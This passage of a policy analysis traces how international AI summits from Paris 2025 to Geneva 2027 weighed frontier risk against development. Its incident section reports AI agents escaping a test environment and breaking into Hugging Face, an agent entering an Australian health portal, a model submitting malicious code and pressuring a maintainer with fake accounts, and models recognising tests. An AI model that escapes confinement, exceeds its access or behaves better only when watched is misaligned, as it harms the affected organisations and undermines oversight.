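The word "speculative" was defensible for loss of control, since the Report's second edition still described existing systems as incapable of it. But if Kratsios also meant weapons and cyberattacks, he was contradicting his own government. *America's AI Action Plan*, which he had signed in July 2025 and praised in New Delhi, warned that the most powerful systems might soon create new national security risks in both areas and called for government testing of frontier models. By the time he spoke, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also added safeguards against biological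 misuse. The misuse of AI in cyberattacks was no longer speculative either, since Anthropic had reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign.

Both Americans also argued that safety policy protects large companies. Vance said that those demanding regulation most aggressively were very often firms that already had an advantage. Kratsios added that a focus on safety shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. The argument about large companies has some basis, since they can absorb compliance costs more easily than start-ups. But Wildeford (2025), in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, replied that the largest technology companies mostly lobby against regulation. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a Californian bill that would have required safeguards on the largest models. The argument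 also fits the summits poorly, because they produced no binding rules and the companies' promises at Seoul applied only to the most advanced models.

Modi claimed that when developers share code openly, "millions of young minds" can make it "safer and better". This is often true of ordinary software, where outsiders find flaws and developers release fixes. It is less true of a model that helps with weapons, because developers cannot withdraw published weights and users can remove the safeguards. Open development can therefore make AI more reliable but also make deliberate misuse harder to prevent.

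### The best case for giving frontier risk less time

None of these speakers set out the sceptical case in much detail, but researchers had. The case begins with experts' disagreement over whether loss of control is plausible. Given that disagreement, a government might reasonably spend its time on harms that are already visible and on measures known to work.

However, experts can disagree about a danger without their average estimate of it being low. If half of a group put the chance of a catastrophe at zero and the other half at 10%, the average is 5%, far more than any government would accept from a power station. Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of arithmetic. They argue that there are no comparable past events from which to calculate such a probability, and no accepted theory from which to derive it, so the figures are only guesses expressed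 as numbers. This is a good reason not to base policy on the 5%, but an equally good reason not to assume that the probability is close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor made their fullest case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025, two months after the Paris summit. They do not deny that AI is important, and compare it with electricity and the internet. Their argument has four main steps:

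1. A new AI method does not change society by itself. Companies have to turn it into products, and people and organisations then have to adapt to using them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work.
2. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators, insurers and customers demand reliability. Society therefore has time to find and correct many problems.
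3. A very capable system need not be a powerful one. Organisations can limit what it has access to, monitor it and build in ways to shut it down, using methods familiar from computer security and engineering.
4. A model often cannot tell good uses from bad ones. A request for a persuasive email may come from a marketer or a fraudster. The best defences against misuse are therefore often elsewhere, for example in the filters that catch fraudulent emails.

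This is the strongest argument for a summit about the spread of AI. If both the benefits and the harms of AI are limited mainly by how societies adapt, then skills, institutions and access deserve most of the programme. The main result of Active Site's laboratory trial also fits this argument.

The argument about slow adoption is weaker for attackers, because a criminal can use a new model on the day it appears and ignore its mistakes, without having to persuade regulators, train staff and plan for failures as a hospital does. The third step depends on organisations limiting what AI systems can do, and competition gives them a reason to allow more. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, which showed that even a leading developer could fail to keep agents confined.

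Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend a different course from the one the summit hosts took. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is above zero, and conclude that governments should fund research and collect evidence to find out. In November 2025, they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster progress than they do. The two sides agreed that alignment was unsolved and that governments needed to be able to track what the AI industry was doing. A host who followed the leading sceptics would have spent less time on extreme scenarios but kept the work on testing and shared evidence.

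Another argument was that progress had slowed. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users found it a smaller advance than they had expected. Within days, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He said people worried about AI had predicted that one model would begin to improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising. Sacks praised the improvements in quality and price and did not claim that progress had stopped, but other commentators used GPT-5 to argue that AI had reached a plateau.

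The idea of a plateau was doubtful even then. METR measured a longer time horizon for GPT-5 than for any earlier model, roughly in line with the existing trend. By the New Delhi summit, models had made large gains on METR's tasks and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which made the idea untenable.

Sacks's own observation that the leading models were close in capability has held up better. In autumn 2026, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were still almost level on Epoch AI's index. His confidence that AI would not speed up its own development looks less justified, since METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. Close competition also doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker has more places to look for weak safeguards when several companies have models that could help.

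### Access, development and present harms

A government could want a different summit without believing any of this. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's electronics and IT ministry, said in a speech quoted by the Atlantic Council that the present wave of AI was "probably the last opportunity" for countries of the Global South to truly grow. He may be too pessimistic about later opportunities, but the concern is serious, because delay could also do permanent harm if a country falls behind now and cannot catch up.

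Kratsios, who wanted to sell developing countries American technology, described their problems similarly. He said that they lacked finance and technical skills, and that the gap in how well countries used AI was growing. Singh, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection Carnegie published after the summit, argued that development is a legitimate basis for international cooperation on AI and need not wait for governments to settle safety questions. Singh is right, because countries have no obligation to solve frontier developers' problems before discussing their own hospitals and schools.

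There is also a practical argument that most of the governments in New Delhi could not have changed how the most capable models are tested, because a few companies in a few countries build them. These governments could do much more about teaching, public services and false content. Modi asked for stronger protection of children and for labels on AI-generated material, which he compared to nutrition labels on food. Vaishnaw said other countries wanted to copy India's new rules on synthetic content, according to Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

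These are good reasons for giving development most of the programme, but weaker reasons for leaving out weapons and loss of control. An epidemic started with AI's help would not stay in the country that built the model, and poorer countries would often have less money and fewer hospital beds to deal with it. A government that cannot test models itself has more to gain than Britain or the United States from an international agreement under which others test them.

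French and American officials agreed on giving frontier risk less prominence, but they disagreed about what should replace it. Bouverot told reporters, "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks," according to The News' *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation* (2025), but she wanted a broader discussion of harm, including AI's effects on jobs and the environment. Kratsios described concern about climate as an ideological excuse for bureaucracy. It is hard to see how the same evidence could have led both sides to give frontier risk less prominence.

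India has the best answer to the charge of neglect. In June 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published a conversation with Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the Report's panel, to correct the "narrative" that the country had left frontier risks behind. Some evidence supports him. Vaishnaw had written the foreword to the Report, and on the summit's fifth day he told a press conference that 12 institutions were working on AI safety in a network, where the government had originally planned one. He also asked at an event linked to the summit how governments could balance AI's benefits against its harms, according to Outlook Business' *We are measuring AI's positive and negative impact on society* (2026). India was clearly doing safety work at home, which makes it more surprising that the summit's declaration named no frontier risk, and less likely that Indian officials thought the subject unimportant.

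### When the themes were fixed

| Date | The agenda | The evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The Seoul ministers call the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" | The Report, interim edition |
| July 2024 | France is developing an alternative approach | |
| 29 January 2025 | | The Report, first full edition |
| 30 January 2025 | Date of the leaked Paris draft | |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit, where Modi announces the Indian one | |
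| April and May 2025 | | Virology Capabilities Test; extra safeguards for Claude Opus 4 |
| 6 June 2025 | India opens a public consultation on its summit | |
| July and August 2025 | | Extra safeguards for ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
| 18 September 2025 | India has published its seven themes | |
| October 2025 | | The Report, first update |
| 3 February 2026 | | The Report, second full edition |
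| 10 February 2026 | Date of the revised New Delhi draft | |
| 16–21 February 2026 | New Delhi summit, including a one-day extension | |

France's summit had its new title by May 2024, when the Seoul ministers used it in the passage on risk thresholds that Transformer quotes. The same ministers still expected proposals on severe risks before the Paris meeting, so the title had not settled the content. Two months later, Pouget (2024) wrote in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that Paris still had to refine its "alternative vision". That same week, Bouverot was calling for "concrete action" (Axios, *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert*, 2024). The summit's direction was clear by the end of July, six months before the Report's first full edition.

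India also chose its direction early. In June 2025, MyGov's *Public Consultation* (2025) invited citizens to help shape a summit that would mark a "strategic shift, from action to measurable impact". It received more than 600 responses. According to Northeast Herald's *Big tech, bigger diplomacy*, Krishnan said these and other discussions had shaped the themes. Consulting the public is a legitimate way to choose priorities, but the government had announced the main change before anyone replied.

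Digital India's *Logo and Key Flagship Initiatives for the India-AI Impact Summit 2026 unveiled* (2025) lists the summit's seven themes as of 18 September, including "Safe & Trusted AI". The draft declaration of 10 February, published by the Council of the European Union, used the heading "Secure and Trusted AI" instead. Britain had also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, but had explained that security meant weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. The New Delhi drafters gave no such explanation. India's original theme was broad enough to include frontier risk, so the choice of themes does not explain why the declaration left it out.

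The Report's first full edition came out months after France changed direction, and the second came out months after India chose its themes, so neither edition can have caused the decision that preceded it. The Trump administration cannot have caused France's change of direction either, because the American election was still more than three months away in July 2024, but it may have influenced the final negotiations. Torchio reported that the American delegation objected to references to existential risk, but none of the three known versions of the Paris statement contains such a reference. Either the objection concerned a different text, or Torchio's account was inaccurate.

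The timing counts more strongly against an evidence-based explanation for India's agenda. Between the Paris summit and the publication of India's seven themes, three companies reported that they could no longer rule out their models giving serious help with biological weapons. If the organisers had been following that evidence, they would have had a reason to give the subject more room than Paris did.

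The leaked Paris text is dated one day after the Report's release, and the New Delhi text one week after the second edition, but these dates are weaker evidence than they seem. Officials negotiate such texts for weeks and are reluctant to add a disputed subject at the end. The release dates also don't show when officials learned of the findings, because the French and Indian nominees to the Report's panel saw drafts before the public did.

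The timeline doesn't show whether the priorities were sincere or convenient. A government that cared only about development and one that cared only about investment would both have chosen their themes early and kept them when the Report appeared. Minutes of the planning meetings, or earlier drafts showing who removed what, would be much better evidence of motive.

### Political explanations

The best evidence for a political explanation is what the hosts celebrated. Macron presented €109 billion of investment as a main achievement of his summit, and Wildeford judged that its main outcome was a successful fundraising campaign for French AI. Wildeford also noted that Mistral, the leading French developer, had promised a safety framework at Seoul and had not produced one by the summit, which gave France a reason to avoid a session on who had kept their promises. On the second day in New Delhi,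 Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment over two years, according to News On AIR's *AI Is the Fifth Industrial Revolution* (2026), and by the fifth day he reported $250 billion in pledges for infrastructure alone. That is about 200 times the budget of the Indian government's AI programme, which Krishnan put at close to $1.25 billion in CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan*. 9DASHLINE's *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* accused India of settling for status and for money from technology companies it had previously criticised. Kratsios announced in his speech new finance for countries buying American AI. These interests fit the timing and tone of both summits, but they don't show that anyone removed frontier risk from the agenda to please investors. Several of the largest investors were companies that had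 publicly warned about that risk.

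## Incidents and the return of frontier risk to leaders' meetings in 2026

In November 2026, 21 months after the Paris summit, President Macron hosted another meeting on AI in Paris. This time the participants signed a text that named cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The meeting was one of several that autumn at which leaders returned to frontier risk. None was part of the summit series, whose next meeting is in Geneva in June 2027.

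Since the New Delhi summit, AI agents have broken into computer systems that nobody intended them to access, and several heads of AI companies have publicly warned about the direction of their industry. The autumn meetings will therefore test whether leaders set their agendas according to the evidence.

### Four incidents

The first incident became public in November 2025, before the New Delhi summit, when Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only at a few decision points. The hackers got into a small number of their targets. Claude made mistakes that hindered them, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as secret. Almost all of this account comes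 from Anthropic, and outsiders could check little of it.

Unlike the hackers in that case, the people running the AI in the three incidents of 2026 did not intend to break into anyone's systems.

In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

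In July, a group of OpenAI agents got out of the company's test environment, coordinated with one another without permission and broke into Hugging Face. The UN's scientific panel described the case in September, as the General Assembly opened, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Bengio saw the incident as one in which the conditions for loss of control came together outside a laboratory.

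Also in July, Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. The conditions were unusual because the testers had turned off the model's cyber safeguards and given it internet access.

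The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often, which counts against the explanation that it took the target to be part of an exercise. When the testers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so it did not simply fail to recognise the harm. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may come from better training, from recognising the test, or from both.

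| Incident | When it happened | When the public could read about it | Who wanted an attack | Known direct harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | Autumn 2025 | November 2025 | Hackers linked to the Chinese state | Intrusions at a few organisations |
| Australian health data | June 2026 | 23 September 2026 | Nobody | Minor, according to the prime minister |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | By September 2026 | Nobody | Unauthorised access; people stopped it |
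| AI Security Institute test | July 2026 | By October 2026 | Nobody | None, according to the institute |

### What the incidents say about frequency and severity

By the end of July 2026, well-documented cases had shown that AI agents can get out of a developer's test environment. In experiments in 2024, models had tried to copy themselves, but a common objection was that the scenarios were invented. That objection does not apply to the 2026 cases, which involved real organisations.

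It is much harder to work out how often such things happen. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A rate also needs a denominator, the number of times OpenAI ran its agents over the same period, and an estimate of how many cases went unnoticed or unpublished. Suppose, purely for illustration, that OpenAI ran its agents a million times:

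- If every case came to light, the rate is 19 in 1,000,000, or about one in 53,000.
- If only a tenth of cases came to light, the true number is 190 and the rate is about one in 5,300.

With ten million runs instead of one million, both rates would be ten times lower. The published count is compatible with all of these, so a government can't use it to determine whether the problem is growing. More cases may appear because agents misbehave more, companies use more agents, or staff have started to look harder, and any of these could explain the concentration in May and June.

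A low rate would not be very reassuring either. An agent that causes a serious incident once in a million runs will cause about one a day if people run it a million times a day.

The four incidents are also weak evidence of how severe the worst case could be. None caused known deaths or lasting large-scale damage, but people can only report incidents they notice, and those they notice early are likely to be easier to stop. The record is almost entirely about computer security. None of the four involved a biological weapon, so they neither strengthen nor weaken the evidence from the uplift experiments.

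Of the four cases, only the espionage case shows what happens when a capable attacker has a capable model. The damage still depended on which targets people chose, and the hackers might have got into some of the same organisations without AI. Anthropic could measure how much work Claude did, but not how much less the hackers would have achieved without it.

### The call from Norway and Finland

In mid-September the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, explained to the news agency NTB why he had become involved. He said governments would have intervened if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. He found it striking that the leaders of three of the largest American AI companies were warning about developments in their own businesses, and said he was in close contact with colleagues abroad about how to respond. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har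 fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), which carried the interview, names the three leaders as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, and reports that more than 1,000 AI workers in the United States had signed an appeal to slow development.

Five days after that article, on 21 September, Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement of about a page, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on the margins of the UN General Assembly. As evidence, its signatories said that AI systems had recently been "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems" and cited a warning from "leading scientists and executives" that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks.

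They made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold.

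The return of thresholds is significant because they had been missing from the governments' texts since Seoul. But the leaders did not say what the thresholds should be, and an institution cannot convene anyone about an undefined threshold. It is also unclear who would make the testing mandatory. The leaders asked this of companies, which can promise to test their own models but cannot legally oblige competitors to do the same, and no signatory promised to pass a law.

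The call does not mention the Report or biological weapons, although developers had been adding safeguards against such weapons for more than a year. It draws on what had been in the news that summer. The Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives a similar background, citing warnings by researchers and company leaders and the UN secretary-general's description of uncontrolled AI as one of three existential risks, along with climate change and inequality.

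The first signatories included the leaders of rich countries such as Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but also the presidents of Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Moldova. They also asked governments to avoid widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. Their support for the text weakens the idea that countries outside the main AI powers see frontier risk as a matter for others.

The list at the launch included none of the five governments that had hosted or were about to host a summit in the series (Britain, South Korea, France, India and Switzerland). The United States, China and Japan were also missing, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Although Britain was not on the list, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI while Britain held the presidency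 of the G20 group of large economies.

### The Security Council, Washington and Beijing

Two days after the call appeared, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France held the Council's presidency that month, and its foreign minister chaired the meeting. The Council deals with threats to international peace and security, so France had to explain why AI belonged there. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

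Critics had wanted France to make nearly the same case at its own summit in 2025, when some of the evidence for it was already available in the Report's first full edition.

Albanese disclosed the breach of the Australian health portal on the same day. He had signed the call two days earlier and may already have known about the breach, but the other leaders could not have learned of it from his announcement. The Hugging Face incident fits the call's description of recent events just as well.

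Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had taken the same position in New Delhi seven months earlier, and the summer's incidents had evidently not changed it. The Center on International Cooperation places China on the opposite side of the argument.

The American government was still willing to discuss the subject with China directly. In September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again when they met in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account called for AI to remain under human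 control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. It is therefore hard to say what either government would have to do differently. An incident channel could still be useful to both governments without any wider agreement, because a government that sees an AI agent attacking its systems needs to find out quickly whether another state is responsible.

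The US government rejected global governance of AI in the Security Council, though it had warned about AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks in its 2025 action plan. These positions are consistent if Washington objects to international institutions rather than to discussing frontier risk. In that case, evidence of frontier risk may persuade American officials to talk to Beijing, but it gives them no reason to accept a UN body.

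### The Paris Call

Macron's meeting at the Élysée on 9 November was much smaller than his summit. About 50 people took part, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and many joined by video. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), Macron said that AI posed "real risks to our collective security" and that this was already apparent.

The text that came out of the meeting says much more about frontier risk than the 2025 Paris statement, where information integrity was the only kind of risk that governments named. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives it in full. Its signatories made three main commitments:

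1. **Evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers are to establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. It is to concentrate on misuse, including in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy, including loss of control. They also agreed to publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format.
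2. **Responsibility.** Developers are to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Governments recognised the need for laws that make clear who is accountable for damage on a large scale, including across borders.
3. **Warnings.** Companies and governments are to share information about serious incidents and early signs of harm. Governments committed to offering confidential channels through which employees can report dangers without retaliation.

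The provision on internal use adds to the Seoul commitments. The Hugging Face breach had shown that a model can cause trouble outside the company before any customer has used it, so a safeguard that begins at release would come too late in such a case.

The signatories cited no incident or study as evidence. They referred instead to earlier political work, including the Seoul company commitments, the September call and the Security Council meeting. The Report is absent here too, although Bengio's safety organisation, LawZero, endorsed the text. The leaders evidently assumed the risk was real, which Bouverot had not done in February 2025.

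The wording leaves companies much discretion. They are to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in ways consistent with existing arrangements. A company that already lets outsiders test its models could reasonably conclude that it doesn't need to do anything more. The French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared risk limits. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it also sets no condition for stopping. Companies must have a way to turn a model off, but the declaration does not specify when they must use it.

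In another respect, the new text goes further than Seoul, where each company chose its own thresholds. Its signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. The effect depends on how demanding those standards are, and many countries do not yet have any.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), omits the word. Canada may have posted a slightly earlier draft, and the omission does not change the commitments.

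Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Google and Meta had both accepted the Seoul commitments and the much milder ones at New Delhi. Without them, the call covers only some of the frontier companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral did sign. Mistral was late with its Seoul promise, so its signature is worth checking against what it publishes.

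Britain and other governments had added their names by the following day. The text deals directly with weapons and cyberattacks, so Britain's decision to sign it is much more consistent with its complaint about the 2025 Paris statement than its decision to sign in New Delhi.

### Bridgetown

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, on 23 November, the UN and the government of Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. The organisers expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, with some attending online. They excluded military uses of AI and planned no negotiated outcome, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

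António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, ended the meeting by asking member states to start discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He wanted it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries to implement these. His envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, had described the idea as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions, not as a treaty or regulation. Guterres wanted the framework within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His term ends in December 2026, so the deadline will pass to his successor.

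Guterres cited warnings from leading developers, recent outages and cyberattacks, and AI systems behaving in ways "even their developers did not always anticipate" (allAfrica, 2026). The outages are weaker support than the rest. They show that societies depend on fragile digital systems, which would be true without advanced AI, although this dependence does make an AI-enabled attack more damaging.

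The Bridgetown meeting suggests that a summit for developing countries need not choose between access and safety. Its second roundtable was about access, inclusion and languages. Gill pointed out that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. He said that models may come from only a couple of places, but the risk can travel anywhere. A new brief from the UN's scientific panel also linked inclusion to safety, because AI models can be less safe in languages their developers have neglected. Companies in New Delhi had promised to test models across languages mainly to make them more useful, but at Bridgetown this testing was also a safety measure.

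Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was more concerned with power. She agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of sale. A small state cannot easily impose such a condition on its own, because a supplier can do without its market. Macron said in a video message that he wanted countries to make acceptance of the Paris Call's principles a condition of market access. That condition would carry far more weight if the EU imposed it.

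Brad Smith of Microsoft, which sells both the most advanced AI models and ordinary ones, said that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread more quickly, particularly in the Global South. The two statements are compatible if he meant that the most advanced models are moving too fast and ordinary ones are being adopted too slowly.

### How many signed

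Reports give different numbers of signatories for both calls, mostly because governments kept joining.

| Date in 2026 | September call | Paris Call | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission | | President of the Republic of Finland |
| 22 September | 21 countries and the Commission | | Stanciuc |
| 9 November | | 6 countries and 10 companies | Prime Minister of Canada |
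| 10 November | | 9 countries and 9 companies | Government of the Netherlands |
| 20 November | 32 countries and the Commission | 17 countries and 10 developers | Global Issues |
| 23 November | | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders | allAfrica |

The September call launched with 22 individual signatories from 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The first governments to sign the Paris Call were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain were on the list by the next day. The Dutch list has one company fewer than the Canadian one because it omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. Macron's figure of 18 is for leaders, so the number of countries may differ.

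France did not sign the September call at its launch and was still not among the signatories on 23 September, when its foreign minister chaired the Security Council. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautioned that not signing did not mean opposing the principle. In November the UN gave a total of 32 countries without listing them, so it is unclear whether France had joined by then. At the Élysée, however, the French government and the other signatories credited the September call with helping lay the groundwork for cooperation.

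Both calls have far fewer signatories than the New Delhi Declaration, which probably made it easier to agree on stronger language.

### Whether the agenda followed the evidence

The September call is the clearest case in this period of leaders acting on evidence. They named recent events that supported giving frontier risk more attention. Støre had also explained publicly what prompted him, which no organiser of the Paris or New Delhi summit did in comparable detail.

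But other kinds of evidence had much less visible effect. Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign three months before the New Delhi summit, yet the summit's declaration does not mention AI-enabled cyberattacks. Neither the campaign nor the developers' earlier judgements on biological weapons visibly affected the agenda, which suggests that agendas do not simply follow the strength of the evidence.

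One reason may be that the espionage case had an obvious human culprit. Officials could treat it as ordinary spying with a better tool and leave it to intelligence agencies, whereas an agent that breaks into a company during a test is harder to fit into an existing category. Another possibility is that it took several cases in one summer to prompt concern. A third is that different governments were in charge. Norway and Finland led the September call, and neither had hosted a summit, so their concern does not show that the Indian government had changed its mind.

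France allows a better comparison because Macron was president at both Paris meetings and had the same interest in attracting investment and promoting French AI companies. Between the meetings, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, models became much more capable, and developers lost confidence in some of their own reassurances. These changes plausibly affected what France wanted to discuss. Its position on loss of control, in particular, shifted in the same direction as the evidence.

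The comparison is still imperfect, because the meetings had different purposes. The 2025 summit had a broad programme and a declaration meant for dozens of governments, while the 2026 meeting was small and had a single theme. A government can hold a short meeting on safety without giving up anything it wanted from the earlier summit, so France may have added frontier risk to its diplomacy without making growth a lower priority.

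There are also other explanations for the change, and they are not mutually exclusive.

**Warnings from inside the companies** have the strongest direct support as an explanation for the return of frontier risk to leaders' meetings. Støre cited the warnings of company leaders as his reason for contacting colleagues abroad. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had written that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the company in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Such warnings are evidence, since these people see models before the public does. But Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgement, and he also considered current models low-risk. Governments may have responded as much to who gave the warnings as to anything new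 in them.

**Public concern** probably made it easier for leaders to act. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data. But the American government signed neither call, so public opinion alone cannot explain why leaders acted. It might have had more influence in countries without large AI companies to protect.

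**Cyber capability** fits the content of the September call best. Every event its signatories described was a failure of computer security, and every government runs systems that an AI agent could attack. A breach is also easier to demonstrate than biological uplift, because investigators can find out what an intruder did, whereas researchers need a long trial to estimate how much a model would help a novice. Agendas could still follow evidence under this explanation, but it suggests they follow evidence that officials can see and that affects them directly. A risk with no smaller incidents before a disaster would be less likely to reach those agendas.

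**Sovereignty** helps explain what governments asked for. Støre stressed that the companies were large and American, Guterres said power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people, and Mottley wanted her government to have its own switch. Shared standards and conditions on market access would give countries without frontier developers more influence over countries that have them. However, the interest in sovereignty was just as strong in February 2025, when Macron celebrated France's return to the AI race. At that time it favoured building French AI and passing over the risks. Because sovereignty can support either agenda, it does not explain why one replaced the other.

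Most likely, the incidents and warnings together changed what some governments were willing to say, while those governments' interests shaped what they proposed. The sample is also biased towards concern, because governments that did not think frontier risk was important had no reason to sign a call about it. It will be easier to judge at the next summit in the series whether the broader group of governments has changed its view.

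### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host that summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva. The Swiss government outlined the summit in August 2026, a month before the September call, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and progress, and to promote trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, will help to set the summit's scientific direction and mobilise participants, according to BAKOM. Many governments jointly fund CERN's research, and several proposals for international AI testing would require a similar arrangement.

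La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that the Geneva summit's organisers expect to spend nearly six million Swiss francs and have said that sponsors will have no influence. If they keep to that, Geneva will avoid one of the suspicions about the investment announcements in Paris and New Delhi.

Swiss ministers have so far shown more interest in inclusion and human rights than in frontier risk. In July, Albert Rösti, the communications minister, spoke at a UN meeting for a coalition of about 40 countries that promotes freedom online. The threats he named were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. He said Switzerland wanted to emphasise developing countries' participation at its own summit, and to connect rule-making more closely with science and practical uses, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Swissinfo's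 *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026) reported that two days later he welcomed international AI governance as long as it was "minimal".

Rösti said this before the UN panel's account of the Hugging Face breach and before the autumn meetings, so his remarks are a poor guide to the final programme. The organisers could include testing, incident reporting and capability thresholds under the word "safe" without changing their priorities. They also plan preparatory events, called the Road to Geneva, where governments, companies and researchers can propose subjects. The United Arab Emirates, which signed the September call at its launch, will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).
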